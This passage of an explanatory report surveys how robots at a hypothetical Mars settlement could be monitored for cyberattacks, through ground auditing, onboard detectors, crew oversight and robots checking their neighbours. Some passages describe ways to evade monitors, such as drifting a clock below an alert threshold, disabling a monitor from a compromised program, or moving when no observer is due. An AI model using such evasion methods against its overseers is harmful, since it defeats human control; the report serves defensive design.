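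AISecMon merges its sources into a single timeline, the master log. Each telemetry packet appears twice, when the spacecraft generated it and when Earth received it. Commands appear at their release and execution, and scheduled commands also appear at their planned times. In a master log for the hauler, command 5,025 would appear as an execution with no earlier schedule entry or release. A model trained on thousands of ordinary sequences might flag that without a specific rule. But the prototype uses only descriptive information about telemetry and commands, not the measurements inside each packet, so it would not have access to the hauler's position.

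### Simulated attacks and how to score them

The team had no known attacks in its mission data, so it created some. It connected a copy of the mission's real control system to the simulator that operators use for training. The simulator runs the satellite's on-board software and models its orbit, radio link and ground stations. The commands came from the mission's real planning files. The team used a separate computer to stage the attacks, which included password guessing, altered command schedules, jamming and commands from a rogue ground station.

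Each test began with normal operations, continued through the attack and returned to normal. The researchers sometimes took shortcuts, such as using a password they assumed an attacker had already stolen. This reproduced the attack's effect on the records but did not test whether anyone could steal the password.

Roberts and colleagues used these simulated attacks only for testing. They trained the models on normal data alone because they had too few attacks to train on, and because a model trained on simulated attacks might recognise the simulations and miss a real one. Developers can build a model of normal operations without knowing in advance what an attack looks like. Real examples of attacks are slowly becoming available. Abbasi and colleagues describe HoneySat, a decoy that imitates a small satellite and recorded real attackers' activity over several months on the internet.

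Scoring was also difficult because the researchers knew when each attack started and ended, but not which records it had affected. Suppose the control system writes 400 log lines during a ten-minute password attack, and the detector flags five of them. Counting the other 395 as misses would be wrong, because many describe routine work. AISecMon therefore groups nearby alarms into incidents. An incident during an attack counts as a detection, an incident at any other time counts as a false alarm, and an attack with no incident counts as a miss.

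An analyst needs one warning per attack, so it makes sense to count an attack as detected if any alarm occurs during it. But this method can overrate a noisy detector, because a chance alarm during an attack counts as a success. Any detection rate measured this way has to be reported with the number of false alarms.

### First results

The published results cover two simple methods, which the team applied only to the control system's logs. Both convert each message into a list of numbers called an embedding, and messages with similar wording have similar embeddings.

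The first method, clustering, sorted messages into groups and looked for unusual sequences of groups. It raised many alarms on data with no attacks. In tests with password guessing and manipulated commands, most alarms came before or after the attack and almost none during it. Roberts and colleagues judged the method impractical.

Their nearest-neighbour method worked better. It gives each new message an anomaly score based on its distance from the most similar message in a collection of normal ones. With a suitable threshold, it detected some of the simulated attacks, including password guessing, telemetry jamming and the execution of manipulated commands from a planning file. The team has not settled on a threshold or published detection rates.

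The method could miss some misuse of stolen credentials. Before comparing messages, the software removes dates and times, which would otherwise make every message look new. It then assesses each message separately, so a routine drive command sent at two in the morning would look the same as one sent at noon. A model that uses the whole master log might detect the difference, but the team had not yet tested one.

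Normal data caused few false alarms overall, but scores jumped at the start of ground-station passes. If each of the settlement's twenty robots had twelve relay sessions a week, and each session began with one false alarm, analysts would have 240 a week to dismiss. At ten minutes each, that is 40 hours of work, a full week for one person. Staff can add harmless messages to the normal collection so that they stop causing alarms, but they must be careful not to add messages from an undetected attack, which would then be treated as normal too.

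Roberts and colleagues planned to try more advanced models, include every type of data and study false alarms more closely. No results from that work seem to have appeared. The programme of ESA's November 2025 conference on space security lists no follow-up, and none of the six papers in Telespazio Germany's *ESAW 2026 Highlights* (2026) has AISecMon in its title. In one of the six, *Embedding Machine-Learned Anomaly Detection into Relevance-Driven Mission Operations Workflows* (2026), written with the company Intella, Bellomi argues that as fleets grow, the main burden on operators is interpreting weak signals and deciding whether to act. Better detection alone would not remove that burden.

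### ESA's Cyber Security Operations Centre

AISecMon's developers eventually want to connect it to ESA's Cyber Security Operations Centre (C-SOC), where people watch for attacks on the agency's systems. The centre opened on 27 May 2025 at two sites (ESA, 2025). Staff in Darmstadt, Germany, protect the systems that control spacecraft, while those in Redu, Belgium, protect office systems such as email. Either site can support the other. Previously, ESA's centres ran their security separately, and Telespazio Germany's *Cyber Safety and Security Operational Centre (C-SOC)* calls the result partial and fragmented.

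*ESA Security Center* (Erler, 2026) describes the C-SOC in Darmstadt, which cost about €26 million and protects nearly 30 satellites, seven ground stations and the mission control systems against several thousand attacks a month. Only a glass door separates its analysts from the staff who run the ground stations, so the analysts can quickly ask whether a strange signal has an ordinary cause. Supporters of Earth-based auditing have this kind of expertise in mind.

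Software at the centre regularly scans billions of data packets for irregularities. Its false alarm rate is fairly high, and experienced analysts decide which threats are real. Expectations were higher before the centre opened, when Dark Reading reported that AI would help staff tell real attacks from false positives.

The centre might help a colony most before a robot does anything. Erler describes how an intruder can start with a deceptive email to an office worker and move from computer to computer towards the satellite control system. Each step can leave traces on Earth that analysts can see without waiting for an orbiter. If they catch the intruder at the email stage, no false command reaches Mars.

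The records that auditors use on Earth are also vulnerable. Abbasi and colleagues warn that attackers can compromise the ground systems that schedule commands and store telemetry. Keeping the records on Earth protects them from a hacked hauler, but not from someone inside the control room. An operator could reduce the risk by keeping copies at a separate site, under different administrators.

C-SOC serves ESA's existing missions rather than a settlement. *SPACE MISSION SECURITY MONITORING* (Franke, Weber and colleagues, 2024) treats monitoring interplanetary machines from such a centre as a problem with its own difficulties.

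### Records that arrive late or never

One objection to auditing from Earth is that an audit can't start until the records arrive. A model that needs data from every source can't run until the slowest data arrives, which is usually the telemetry that a spacecraft stores between passes.

Roberts and colleagues respond by splitting the work according to when each record becomes available. Planning files exist well before the commands in them take effect. Ground computers write their logs continuously, whether or not a spacecraft is in contact. Live telemetry arrives during a pass and stored telemetry afterwards. The researchers suggest one model for planning files, which could spot unusual commands in advance, and another that combines the files with ground logs between passes.

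In the five-command example, auditors on Earth could have caught the altered route in command 5,023 before transmission, because both the approved plan and the changed command were there. A check at that point would have kept the hauler away from the airlock. It could not have found command 5,025 if that came from a transmitter on Mars, nor could it have found actions caused by altered software or by the hauler's own planning.

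Stored telemetry can fill gaps if the robot has enough memory and the relays have spare capacity. Suppose a conjunction blocks the hauler's telemetry for two weeks while it records its usual 20 megabytes a day, leaving a backlog of 280 megabytes. If half its daily share of the relay network goes to the backlog, clearing it takes four weeks. But the command records for those two weeks would total less than 200 kilobytes, so the hauler could send them first and auditors could reconcile them the same day.

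Some evidence disappears before anyone can send it to Earth. Abbasi and colleagues note that spacecraft often recover from a problem by restarting or correcting their memory, which can erase the traces of an attack. They recommend a journal that software can add to but not overwrite, that survives restarts, and that the spacecraft sends home in small pieces. At 2 megabytes per session and twelve sessions a week, a 50-megabyte copy of the hauler's memory would take about two weeks to reach Earth.

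Robots may never record some of the evidence an auditor needs. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) examines the core Flight System, the NASA software that CryptoLib helps to protect. The software's system and performance logs record when a program starts or crashes, but not which files it opened or what it sent to other programs. The event log gives operators more information, but a malicious program can write entries under another program's name. Designers have to decide before launch what a robot will record, because an auditor can't recover a message that was never logged.

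Even with complete records, auditors on Earth would learn of command 5,025 too late to prevent it. By the next relay pass, at 02:30, the hauler would have been at the fuel store for almost three hours.

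## The case for monitoring on the robot itself

A monitor on the hauler could have checked command 5,025 as soon as it arrived. The authentication code was valid, but the command ordered the hauler to drive somewhere outside the day's plan, at an hour when haulers are normally parked. Software with a copy of the plan or a record of normal behaviour could have detected both without waiting for an orbiter, wherever the command came from. Stargate checks only commands that pass through it on the ground, and Ramsey and colleagues also exclude attacks by a compromised onboard computer.

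The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit organisation that advises the US government on space, has argued for on-board monitoring for years. Bailey, Speelman and colleagues (2019) wrote that the "backbone" of a spacecraft's defences should be an intrusion detection system, software that looks for signs of an attack. They thought designers relied too much on protection at the boundary, so an attacker who got through would face few defences inside.

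Bailey and Tinney (2026) argued for onboard monitoring in *SpaceCOP*, a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference in August. Authentication identifies the sender, but an authenticated command can still demand too much torque from a motor or switch off a protection. Monitoring from the ground leaves gaps because an attack may happen between contact windows or take effect before an operator can respond. Spacecraft often don't send back the most useful evidence, such as which programs are running. The attack may also come from systems on Earth, in which case the auditors may be relying on computers the intruder controls.

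The US Department of Homeland Security, which paid for much of this work, came to a similar view. Its technical lead for space systems, Ernest Wong, said at the CyberSat conference that much detection relies on telemetry, where too many attacks don't show up (Via Satellite, 2025).

Spacecraft are also easier to monitor because their operations are predictable. Bailey and colleagues point out that operators rarely depart from tested procedures and schedule most work well in advance. A hauler that makes nine identical trips a day would be almost as predictable, though a robot that repairs pipes would not.

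### From attack techniques to indicators of behaviour

SPARTA (Space Attack Research and Tactic Analysis) is a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft that dates from October 2022. Existing catalogues of computer attacks covered only systems on the ground. SPARTA sorts attacks by tactic (the attacker's aim) and technique (the method). In an example from the Aerospace Corporation, the tactic is gaining initial access to a spacecraft and the technique is exploiting a trusted relationship.

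A list of attack techniques doesn't tell a programmer what to look for in a robot's data. Aerospace engineers therefore tried the 50 techniques they rated most serious on simulated spacecraft. Some simulations used real flight hardware in a laboratory, and others used digital twins, which are detailed software copies of a satellite. From the logs, the engineers identified almost 200 indicators of behaviour, which are patterns of activity that suggest an attack. *Hacking Space to Defend It* (Tinney and Bailey, 2025) sorts these indicators into ten categories, including unauthorised commands, misuse of keys, false time signals and changes to software.

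Security staff on Earth more often use indicators of compromise, such as the digital fingerprint of a known malicious file. A match is close to proof. An indicator of behaviour only makes an attack more likely, but it can reveal an attack that nobody has seen before. These examples come from the Aerospace Corporation's list, with a possible equivalent for the settlement:

| Indicator | Pattern | Possible case at the settlement |
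|---|---|---|
| UACE-3 | Legitimate command with a dangerous value | Drive to the pit at six times normal speed |
| UACE-4 | Legitimate command at an unexpected time | Drive to the pit at 02:00 |
| UACE-14 | Unexpected exit from safe mode, a minimal state in which a machine waits for instructions | Hauler restarts while engineers are still investigating a fault |
| UACE-26 | Command from another craft outside approved hours | Inspection robot sends a hauler an order at night |
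| UCEB-3 | Unexpected access to a decryption key | Camera software reads the hauler's command key |

Each indicator has a machine-readable pattern, but engineers have to adapt it to their own robot. The pattern for UACE-3, for example, requires both a value above the safe limit and a target other than the expected subsystem. If copied literally, it would miss an order for excessive speed sent to the wheels, because the wheels are the expected target.

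Translating 200 indicators by hand for every spacecraft would be slow. Tinney and Bailey describe software that compared the indicators with 92,450 distinct telemetry measurement names and found 90,598 matches. This shows that the data often exists, but a rule built on it might still miss an attack.

### How SpaceCOP works

The open-source version of SpaceCOP, Aerospace's intrusion detector, runs as an application inside NASA's core Flight System. It reads the messages that pass between the spacecraft's programs. An added component in the operating system also lets it observe system calls, which are requests a program makes to do things such as open a file or start another program.

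| What SpaceCOP monitors | What raises an alert |
|---|---|
| Commands | Unknown messages, floods of messages, unusual values or times |
| Files | Any addition, change or deletion in critical folders |
| Storage | Free space below a set limit |
| Memory | A program that uses more than its limit |
| Processes | A new program, or one that uses too much processor time |
| System calls | Suspicious requests to the operating system |
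| Clock | An unexpected jump in time |

The clock check shows how an attack technique becomes a detection rule. An attacker may change a spacecraft's clock, which on a hauler could make a stored command run at the wrong time or an expired one acceptable. To detect the jump in time, SpaceCOP reads the clock repeatedly, compares each reading with the expected one and raises an alert if they differ by more than five seconds. It then stores the new reading for the next comparison.

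This catches a sudden change but could miss a gradual one. An attacker who moved the clock by three seconds between checks would stay below the five-second limit and could make it wrong by an hour after 1,200 checks. Operators can also change the limit by command, so an intruder with command access could raise it before changing the clock.

In 2025 the prototype had about 30 detections and ran in NOS3, NASA's free spacecraft simulator. Tinney and Bailey tested it with ransomware and with Blackout, a rogue flight program that gives an attacker full control of the operating system. SpaceCOP detected the malicious processes, the changed and deleted files, and the system commands. The two presentations include no detection rate, false-alarm rate or power consumption. According to them, SpaceCOP does not overwhelm the computer's resources, but a simulator on Earth is an easy test of that.

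An earlier version flew on the small satellite Slingshot-1 in 2022 and detected simulated attacks, according to ABI Research's *The Future of Cyber Resilience in Orbit*. In November 2025 Bailey was still asking satellite operators to try the current tools on real spacecraft.

### A neural network for each type of message

Fixed limits miss combinations of values that are normal separately but strange together. SpaceCOP's first public release therefore includes an early version of a learned detector made of autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Engineers train it on normal data only, so it rebuilds normal messages well and unusual ones badly. A common anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences:

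score = (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²

Here x is each value in the message and y is the network's reconstruction. Suppose a hauler reports three values, scaled from 0 to 1, while driving up a gentle slope:

| Value | Reported | Rebuilt | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Slope | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Motor current | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The score is 0.26. If normal messages score below 0.05, the monitor raises an alert. Motor current accounts for 96 per cent of the score, so the alert can list it as the cause. A simple limit on current would not have flagged it, because a current of 0.90 might be ordinary on a steep slope.

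Bailey and Tinney train a separate autoencoder for each type of command and telemetry message, which they say makes the models simpler and more accurate. In their example, the network for reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite, detects an abnormal torque. But a network trained only on motor messages can't detect that the hauler has no reason to be driving. The training data also came from scripted normal behaviour in the laboratory, so it is bound to be tidier than data from a month of work in dust.

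A model of command order would reveal some anomalies that single messages don't. *Space Vehicle Onboard Cyber Defense using AI/ML* (Cohen, 2022) outlines one for Slingshot. In the example design, the network takes the last ten commands, each belonging to one of five types, and estimates how likely each type is to come next. Two unloading commands in a row would look odd. But if all drives counted as one type, a drive to the fuel store would look as normal as a drive to the pit.

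### Four levels of monitoring

Bailey and Tinney grade missions by where their operators have placed sensors:

| Level | Monitoring |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Ground only: ordinary network traffic at the boundary, and reports from some computers |
| 2 | Reports from all ground computers, and inspection of commands on their way to the spacecraft |
| 3 | Level 2 plus a search for intrusions in the returned telemetry, and a detector on the spacecraft |

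They urge operators to go beyond Level 1. Level 3 keeps all the ground monitoring and adds to it, so even the strongest supporters of on-board detection don't propose replacing auditors on Earth. ESA's AISecMon would supply part of Level 3 but not the detector on the spacecraft. The scale measures only coverage, so a mission with a poor detector on board would still reach the top level.

### Checking a rule at every moment

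A monitor can also check whether a robot is obeying a written requirement while the robot works, which engineers call runtime verification. The hard part is turning an ordinary sentence into a condition that a computer can evaluate. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (Etumi, Taylor and Farrell, 2025) collects 116 requirements and identifies five new reusable patterns. One of these, the keep-out zone, comes from Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station that must avoid certain areas.

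For the settlement, the plain requirement might be "a hauler must not drive in the fuel store." In FRETISH, the restricted English of a NASA requirements tool called FRET, it becomes:

Whenever moving Hauler shall immediately satisfy !FuelStore

The exclamation mark means "not". FRET converts the sentence into temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

G(moving → ¬FuelStore)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". Engineers still have to connect the two terms to sensors. They might count the hauler as moving if its wheels turn faster than 0.02 metres per second, and as inside the fuel store if it is within 20 metres of the tank. The monitor then evaluates the rule again with each new reading:

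| Time | Moving | In fuel store | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:35 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 23:38 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 23:40 | No | Yes | Yes |

The alarm comes at 23:38, but the rule applies only to moving robots, so the hauler satisfies it again two minutes later, when it has parked beside the tank. A better rule would be G(FuelStore → ApprovedVisit), which allows the hauler to be at the fuel store only during an approved visit. The monitor would then need a trustworthy copy of the approvals.

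Several of the five experts Etumi and colleagues interviewed said that a robot might reasonably enter a forbidden zone for a short, tolerable time. Standard temporal logic and the current version of FRET can't express such a time limit, so engineers would have to add a timer by other means. Only three of the 116 requirements set boundaries of this kind, though all five experts had often encountered rules that keep a robot inside a perimeter.

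Such a rule is useful mainly because it works whatever caused the movement. A forged command, altered software or a detour the hauler chose itself would all trigger the same alarm at 23:38, as long as the position reading was correct.

### Rules and learned detectors

A learned detector can flag unfamiliar activity that nobody thought to write a rule against, but it needs good examples of normal work. Lolive, Auriol and Nicomette (2025), in *Towards Embedded Intrusion Detection in Satellites*, prefer to avoid machine learning where they can. They found no public training data for satellites, and they say deep-learning models are hard to explain and may need too much memory. Their design examines traffic at three points: when encrypted messages arrive, after decryption, and on the internal network that connects the satellite's programs. A command firewall blocks any command on a list of dangerous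 ones, whether it comes from the ground or from a compromised instrument.

Two teams tried to detect suspicious message sequences and got very different results. In a four-month project in 2024, the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) built a table of which command messages normally follow one another on a simulated satellite. A message that broke the pattern raised an alert, and lookup time did not increase as the table grew. The detector found every anomaly in the tests. Lolive and colleagues did not get satisfactory results with a related method because messages in their simulator did not arrive in a consistent order. The method evidently depends on regular traffic. SwRI also acknowledges that its detector's accuracy depends on the data used to build the table, so a rare but legitimate sequence could raise an alarm.

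Learned detectors can be small enough to run on a robot. Jauernig (2026), in *Integrated Cyberattack Detection for Satellites*, presented an autoencoder with 8,465 parameters, which would take up about 34 kilobytes at four bytes each. It monitors the traffic between a satellite's subsystems, alongside fixed rules and a separate analysis of logs. On a laboratory prototype, each analysis took between 4 and 240 milliseconds. The detector passed 97.18 per cent of normal traffic and wrongly flagged the other 2.82 per cent, which could mean many false alarms on a machine that runs all day. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were right, was about 0.93 when an attacker interfered with whole messages and 0.83 when only part of a message was corrupt.

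### Can radio signals reveal a false command?

In June, Le, Tran and Le (2026) tested even lighter methods in *TinyML-Driven Cybersecurity for Autonomous Spacecraft*. TinyML is machine learning for very small processors. They simulated radio signals under normal conditions and five kinds of attack, turned the signals into images of frequency over time, and trained four simple models to tell them apart. On a small embedded processor, the fastest model took 69.5 millionths of a second per image and the slowest took 7.3 thousandths. All four correctly classified 94 to 95 per cent of the 300 test samples, of which 179 were normal.

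| Attack | Test samples | F1 score across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 30 | 1.00 |
| Unauthorised command | 31 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Imitation of a legitimate signal | 32 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Compromised ground station | 16 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Manipulated data | 12 | 0.27–0.42 |

The second row is surprising because Le and colleagues describe injected commands as "nearly indistinguishable from legitimate traffic" by radio and rank them as the hardest attack to detect, yet their models identified almost all of them.

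The way the team made the data probably explains this. They simulated an injected command by adding an extra signal to the legitimate one, which may have left a detectable trace. The results for normal signals also support this explanation. Precision and recall for these signals both round to 1.00, so the models labelled almost no attacks as normal traffic, and their errors were mainly between one type of attack and another. That is implausibly good for manipulated data, which the team modelled as barely changing the radio signal.

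An intruder with stolen credentials would send an order to the hauler through the real control room, antenna and orbiter, so its radio signal would be normal. A radio detector could help against jamming or an unknown transmitter at the settlement, but detecting the intruder's order requires checking its content, timing or effect.

### When the monitor is on a compromised machine

The most serious objection is that an attacker who takes over the robot may take over its monitor too. The core Flight System offers little protection against this. *Trust Without Boundaries* explains that the system's applications share memory with no barrier between them, and that any application can stop or restart another. If the open-source version of SpaceCOP ran on a hauler, a compromised camera program could shut the monitor down. Lolive and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the flight software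 is trustworthy, but that is a large assumption for a robot that receives updates for fifteen years.

Supporters reply that the monitor should be separate from what it monitors. Aerospace has a second, closed-source version of SpaceCOP that runs in its own environment beside the flight software and also works with other systems. Cohen's design for Slingshot put the flight software on one processor core and a monitor on another, with further detection on a separate processor. The Canadian company DISC has built eClypse, a paperback-sized monitor that attaches to a spacecraft as independent hardware. It had passed extensive laboratory tests but had not flown when Payload's *How Do You Know If Your Satellite Has Been Hacked?* described it.

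The consulting firm Deloitte has tested a separate monitor, Silent Shield, in orbit. Its satellite Deloitte-1, launched in March 2025, carries the monitor behind a data diode, a one-way link that lets Silent Shield receive data from the satellite but not send anything into the satellite's operating software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Satellite Will Help Cyber Defenders Train to Stop Hackers in Orbit* reports that Silent Shield detected all six attacks tried so far, out of 20 planned. Deloitte designed both the attacks and the detector, and it planned to invite outside teams to attack the satellite next.

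A monitor behind a diode can't inspect the hauler's memory directly, so it depends on data from the main computer, which could send false data if compromised. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, CROO, a detector involving the companies BigBear.ai and Redwire, addresses this by looking for signs of an attack in data from parts that the attacker has not reached. For instance, if the navigation software reported that the hauler was parked, a separate motion sensor wired to the monitor could show that it was driving.

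### Power, memory and updates

A separate monitor also uses electricity. One that drew 5 watts continuously would use about 123 watt-hours per Martian day. A hauler whose motors use 500 watts could drive for 15 minutes on that energy, or about 450 metres. This is a small loss for a machine that makes nine trips a day, but it would matter more to a small inspection robot or during a dust storm that reduced solar power.

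Memory is less of a constraint for detectors as small as Jauernig's. Recording every system call or keeping fingerprints of every file would need more memory. The monitor also must not delay the software that steers the robot.

Updating the monitor is harder. A hauler's normal motor current will change as its wheels wear and its routes move to new ground, so engineers will have to adjust the model. At 34 kilobytes, a replacement would use little of the hauler's share of the relay network, but a faulty one could hide an attack or raise an alarm on every trip. Any replacement would also arrive through the same command path that an intruder may control. Engineers can reduce the danger by requiring a separate signing key for changes to the monitor and keeping a basic set of rules in memory that no command can alter. Bailey and colleagues recommend similar protection for the software that returns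 a spacecraft to a safe state.

Even a monitor that works perfectly may warn people too late. SpaceCOP stores its detailed reports on board until somebody requests them, and Tinney and Bailey concede that operators may see the alerts only after the damage is done. An alarm at 23:38 would wait for the relay pass at 02:30 and reach Earth at 02:44. Unless the monitor has authority to stop the hauler, somebody or something much closer than Earth has to receive the alarm.

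## The case for local oversight by crew and other robots

A resident of the settlement could receive the monitor's alarm at 23:38, check a camera at the fuel store and see the hauler beside the tank. If the hauler had a radio-controlled power switch that its main computer could not override, the resident could cut its power seconds later. At 0.5 metres per second, a hauler travels only 60 metres in two minutes.

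Residents can collect evidence that analysts on Earth cannot get for themselves. If a hauler makes an unexplained trip, they can ask whether a colleague moved it, or send another robot to photograph it. Wheel tracks in the dust would show its route even if its log was false. Whatever had caused the trip, residents could also turn the hauler off with a switch. Unplugging it by hand would take much longer, because someone would have to put on a spacesuit and go through the airlock.

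Communication delays with Earth also affect crews. *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges*, by Mavrakis, Law and Shum, cites research on the International Space Station in which delays of only 50 seconds harmed crew members' performance and mood. In simulated missions with longer delays, some crews failed to acknowledge commands. Astronauts in the station study suggested giving crews more autonomy.

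### Investigating an alarm without Earth

An alarm seldom shows what caused it. In *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026) propose a system that helps a crew find the cause without live support from mission control. They designed it for faults, but the procedure would also suit attacks.

An AI agent called the orchestrator coordinates the investigation. It may question the crew, request data and ask for a robot inspection, but it can't steer the robot, decide how likely each explanation is or approve its own requests. Separate software ranks the explanations by likelihood, keeps the official record and checks every request against a set of permissions. Any action that changes the spacecraft needs the crew's authorisation, apart from automatic safety responses that people approved beforehand. When nobody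 is on site, the system may take only reversible actions that people have already authorised.

One of the team's two scenarios adapts a real false alarm. On 14 January 2015 the International Space Station's warning system indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the cabin. The crew retreated to the Russian segment while controllers on Earth traced the alarm to a faulty data unit. On a ship bound for Mars, the same event would unfold like this:

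1. Automatic systems isolate the ventilation. The orchestrator asks the crew to move to a safe area and confirm that everyone is there.
2. It asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or unusual noises. Nobody did.
3. The diagnostic software ranks three explanations: a real leak, a false reading and another cooling fault. A leak now looks less likely, but the module stays isolated because a leak would be so dangerous.
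4. A free-flying robot inspects the suspect equipment with a camera, a thermal imager and an ammonia sensor. It detects no ammonia.
5. The data unit's own diagnostics look inconsistent, so a false reading becomes the leading explanation.
6. The crew authorises a restart of the unit, and the alarm clears. The module reopens only after an independent air measurement and the crew's confirmation.

The record distinguishes between a missing reading, a failed measurement and a measurement that found nothing. An investigator at the settlement would need to make the same distinction, because a blank image from the fuel store doesn't show that the store is empty.

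Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype and ran the ammonia scenario from start to finish. A small tabletop robot talked to the crew, while a mobile robot drove itself to a mock-up of the equipment and photographed it. The spacecraft data and the ammonia reading were simulated, and the mobile robot stood in for the free-flyer. The team has not yet measured whether the system improves diagnoses or tested it with missing, late or conflicting evidence, which an attacker would try to create. The second scenario, a faulty power connector at a lunar base, is only a proposal.

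### Robots that check on their neighbours

A small crew can't watch twenty robots all day, but the robots often pass one another. In *HoLA Robots*, Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023) studied groups in which a central computer plans every route and each robot reports its own position. A compromised robot can enter a forbidden area while reporting that it is still on its route. To counter this, they have every robot report its neighbours' positions too. The planned routes determine which robots should meet and when, so a missing or unexpected sighting raises an alarm.

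Suppose an inspection robot is due to pass hauler 7 on the north track at 10:15. If the hauler reports that it is there but the inspection robot reports an empty track, at least one report is wrong. The same comparison works for tasks. If the hauler reports unloading 300 kg of soil and the plant's scale shows no change, someone should investigate.

A compromised robot that knows everyone's route can slip away when no neighbour is due. The second part of the defence is therefore to release the plan a few steps at a time. Wardega and colleagues simulated 10 to 100 robots on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, where each robot could see only the squares next to it. The table gives the share of trips into forbidden areas that the central computer missed:

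| Steps of the plan released | Robots report only themselves | Robots also report neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16% |
| More than 25 | Up to about 94% | Up to about 64% |

In another test, the computer released as many steps as it could without letting a cautious attacker be sure of escaping notice. It then missed 22 per cent of forbidden trips by bolder attackers in groups of 100. Detection was worse in smaller groups because their members met less often. Attackers succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time when the longest gap between sightings was under 15 time steps, but about 70 per cent of the time when it was 40.

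Twenty robots spread over several kilometres would meet far less often than 100 on that grid, and the haulers are parked at night. Fixed cameras at the fuel store and the airlock would cover the worst gaps. Earth sends one plan a day, so releasing it in small steps would require a trusted computer at the settlement to hold the plan and pass on each step.

### How many false reports a group can tolerate

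When two robots contradict each other, the rest may have to agree on what to do. Computer scientists call a member of a group Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, including sending different messages to different members. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), proved that n members can be sure of agreeing despite f Byzantine ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

when messages carry no signatures. Ten robots can therefore tolerate three that lie, and the settlement's twenty can tolerate six.

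Three robots cannot reliably coordinate if even one of them might lie. A patrol robot might order haulers A and B either to stop or to continue. Honest haulers must both do the same thing, and they must obey the patrol robot if it is honest. If A is ordered to stop but B reports an order to continue, A can't tell whether B is lying or the patrol robot sent two different orders. A has to stop in case the patrol robot is honest. But if the patrol robot did send different orders, B has to continue for the same reason, and the two honest haulers do different things. With a third hauler, all three can compare the orders they received and follow the majority.

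Unforgeable signatures remove the limit. B could not fake an order from the patrol robot, and if the patrol robot signed two contradictory orders, they would prove that it had lied. The proof for unsigned messages also assumes that every message arrives, but a hill between two haulers could block one. Agreement doesn't guarantee truth either, since ten robots with the same faulty map could all agree on the wrong position.

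### Experiments with hostile robots

In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) had 24 small physical robots estimate how much of a floor was white. The robots shared a blockchain, a record that every member stores and none can secretly rewrite. Each robot spent tokens to submit an estimate and earned them back only if the estimate was close to the group's. Robots that always reported zero soon ran out of tokens and lost their influence. The correct answer was 25 per cent, and the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points even when nine of the 24 robots were hostile. That is more hostile robots than the formula allows, but they only sent false estimates and did not attack the blockchain itself.

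A subtler attacker can defeat this filter if new robots can join the group. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated hostile robots that gradually dragged the estimate down by reporting values 0.09 below the group's average, just inside the filter's limit of 0.10. The team's alternative is a vote in which each robot applies its own private test and lists its suspects, and the group removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists.

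In one simulation, the researchers started with 12 honest robots, then added hostile ones in pairs and two more after every removal. When newcomers could vote after a single valid estimate, they voted out honest members, and the hostile share rose as high as 100 per cent. When newcomers first had to supply ten valid estimates, the hostile share still reached 80 per cent at times, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers stopped adding hostile robots. Trials that began with eight physical robots, run once per setting, followed a similar pattern.

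The votes also removed some honest robots. In the simulation a replacement arrived at once, but the settlement on Mars might wait two years for the next cargo ship, so these mistakes would matter more there.

Another method needs only one witness. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) tests it in simulation, with robots that sign accusations and share them. If honest robots never accuse wrongly, at least one of the two robots involved in each accusation is hostile. Every robot then uses the same procedure to pair accusers with accused, and ignores reports from both. In a group of 200 honest and 100 hostile robots, the honest ones eventually blocked all 100 hostile ones, along with up to one honest robot for each.

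Honest robots at a settlement would sometimes accuse other robots wrongly. For example, a robot with a dusty lens might report a hauler missing when it is where it should be. A resident can check by looking out of the window or cleaning the lens, which is a good reason to let robots report contradictions and leave people to settle them.

### Who may authorise what

Zakir and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, in which people set the voting rules, the conditions for an emergency pause and the list of actions that need a human signature, and robots make routine decisions within those limits. Deciding which people should set the limits is the harder problem.

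The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives governments the main responsibility. Article VI requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate state. Under Article VIII, the state that registered a space object retains jurisdiction and control over it and its personnel. If an American company owned the haulers and a European country had registered the inspection robots, two governments would have authority over machines working side by side.

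The treaty does not define "continuing supervision". No state could watch a robot on Mars live, so a government might license the operator, require an audit trail and approve the rules that local staff follow. Article XII opens stations and equipment to representatives of other states, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. That would help a planned inspection but gives a resident no clear right to switch off a neighbour's hauler without notice. Operators would need to agree on such a right before launch.

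Local leaders already have some authority in space. NASA's *Code of Conduct for the International Space Station Crew* (2023) appears in regulations that require the agency's crew members to obey the station's Commander. Simmonds, in *In space, the other side should have the right to be heard*, explains that the Commander may use any reasonable and necessary means, consistent with the authority of the Flight Director on Earth. A separate US rule gives commanders of other NASA missions broad powers to protect people and equipment, but it doesn't cover commercially licensed flights. A private settlement would need rules of its own, perhaps like these:

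| Action | Who may order it |
|---|---|
| Daily haulage | Control room on Earth |
| Emergency stop | Any resident, or Earth |
| Inspection by another robot | Any resident, or Earth |
| Restart after a stop | A resident and the control room together |
| Software update | Two people, at least one of them on Earth |

### When residents and Earth disagree

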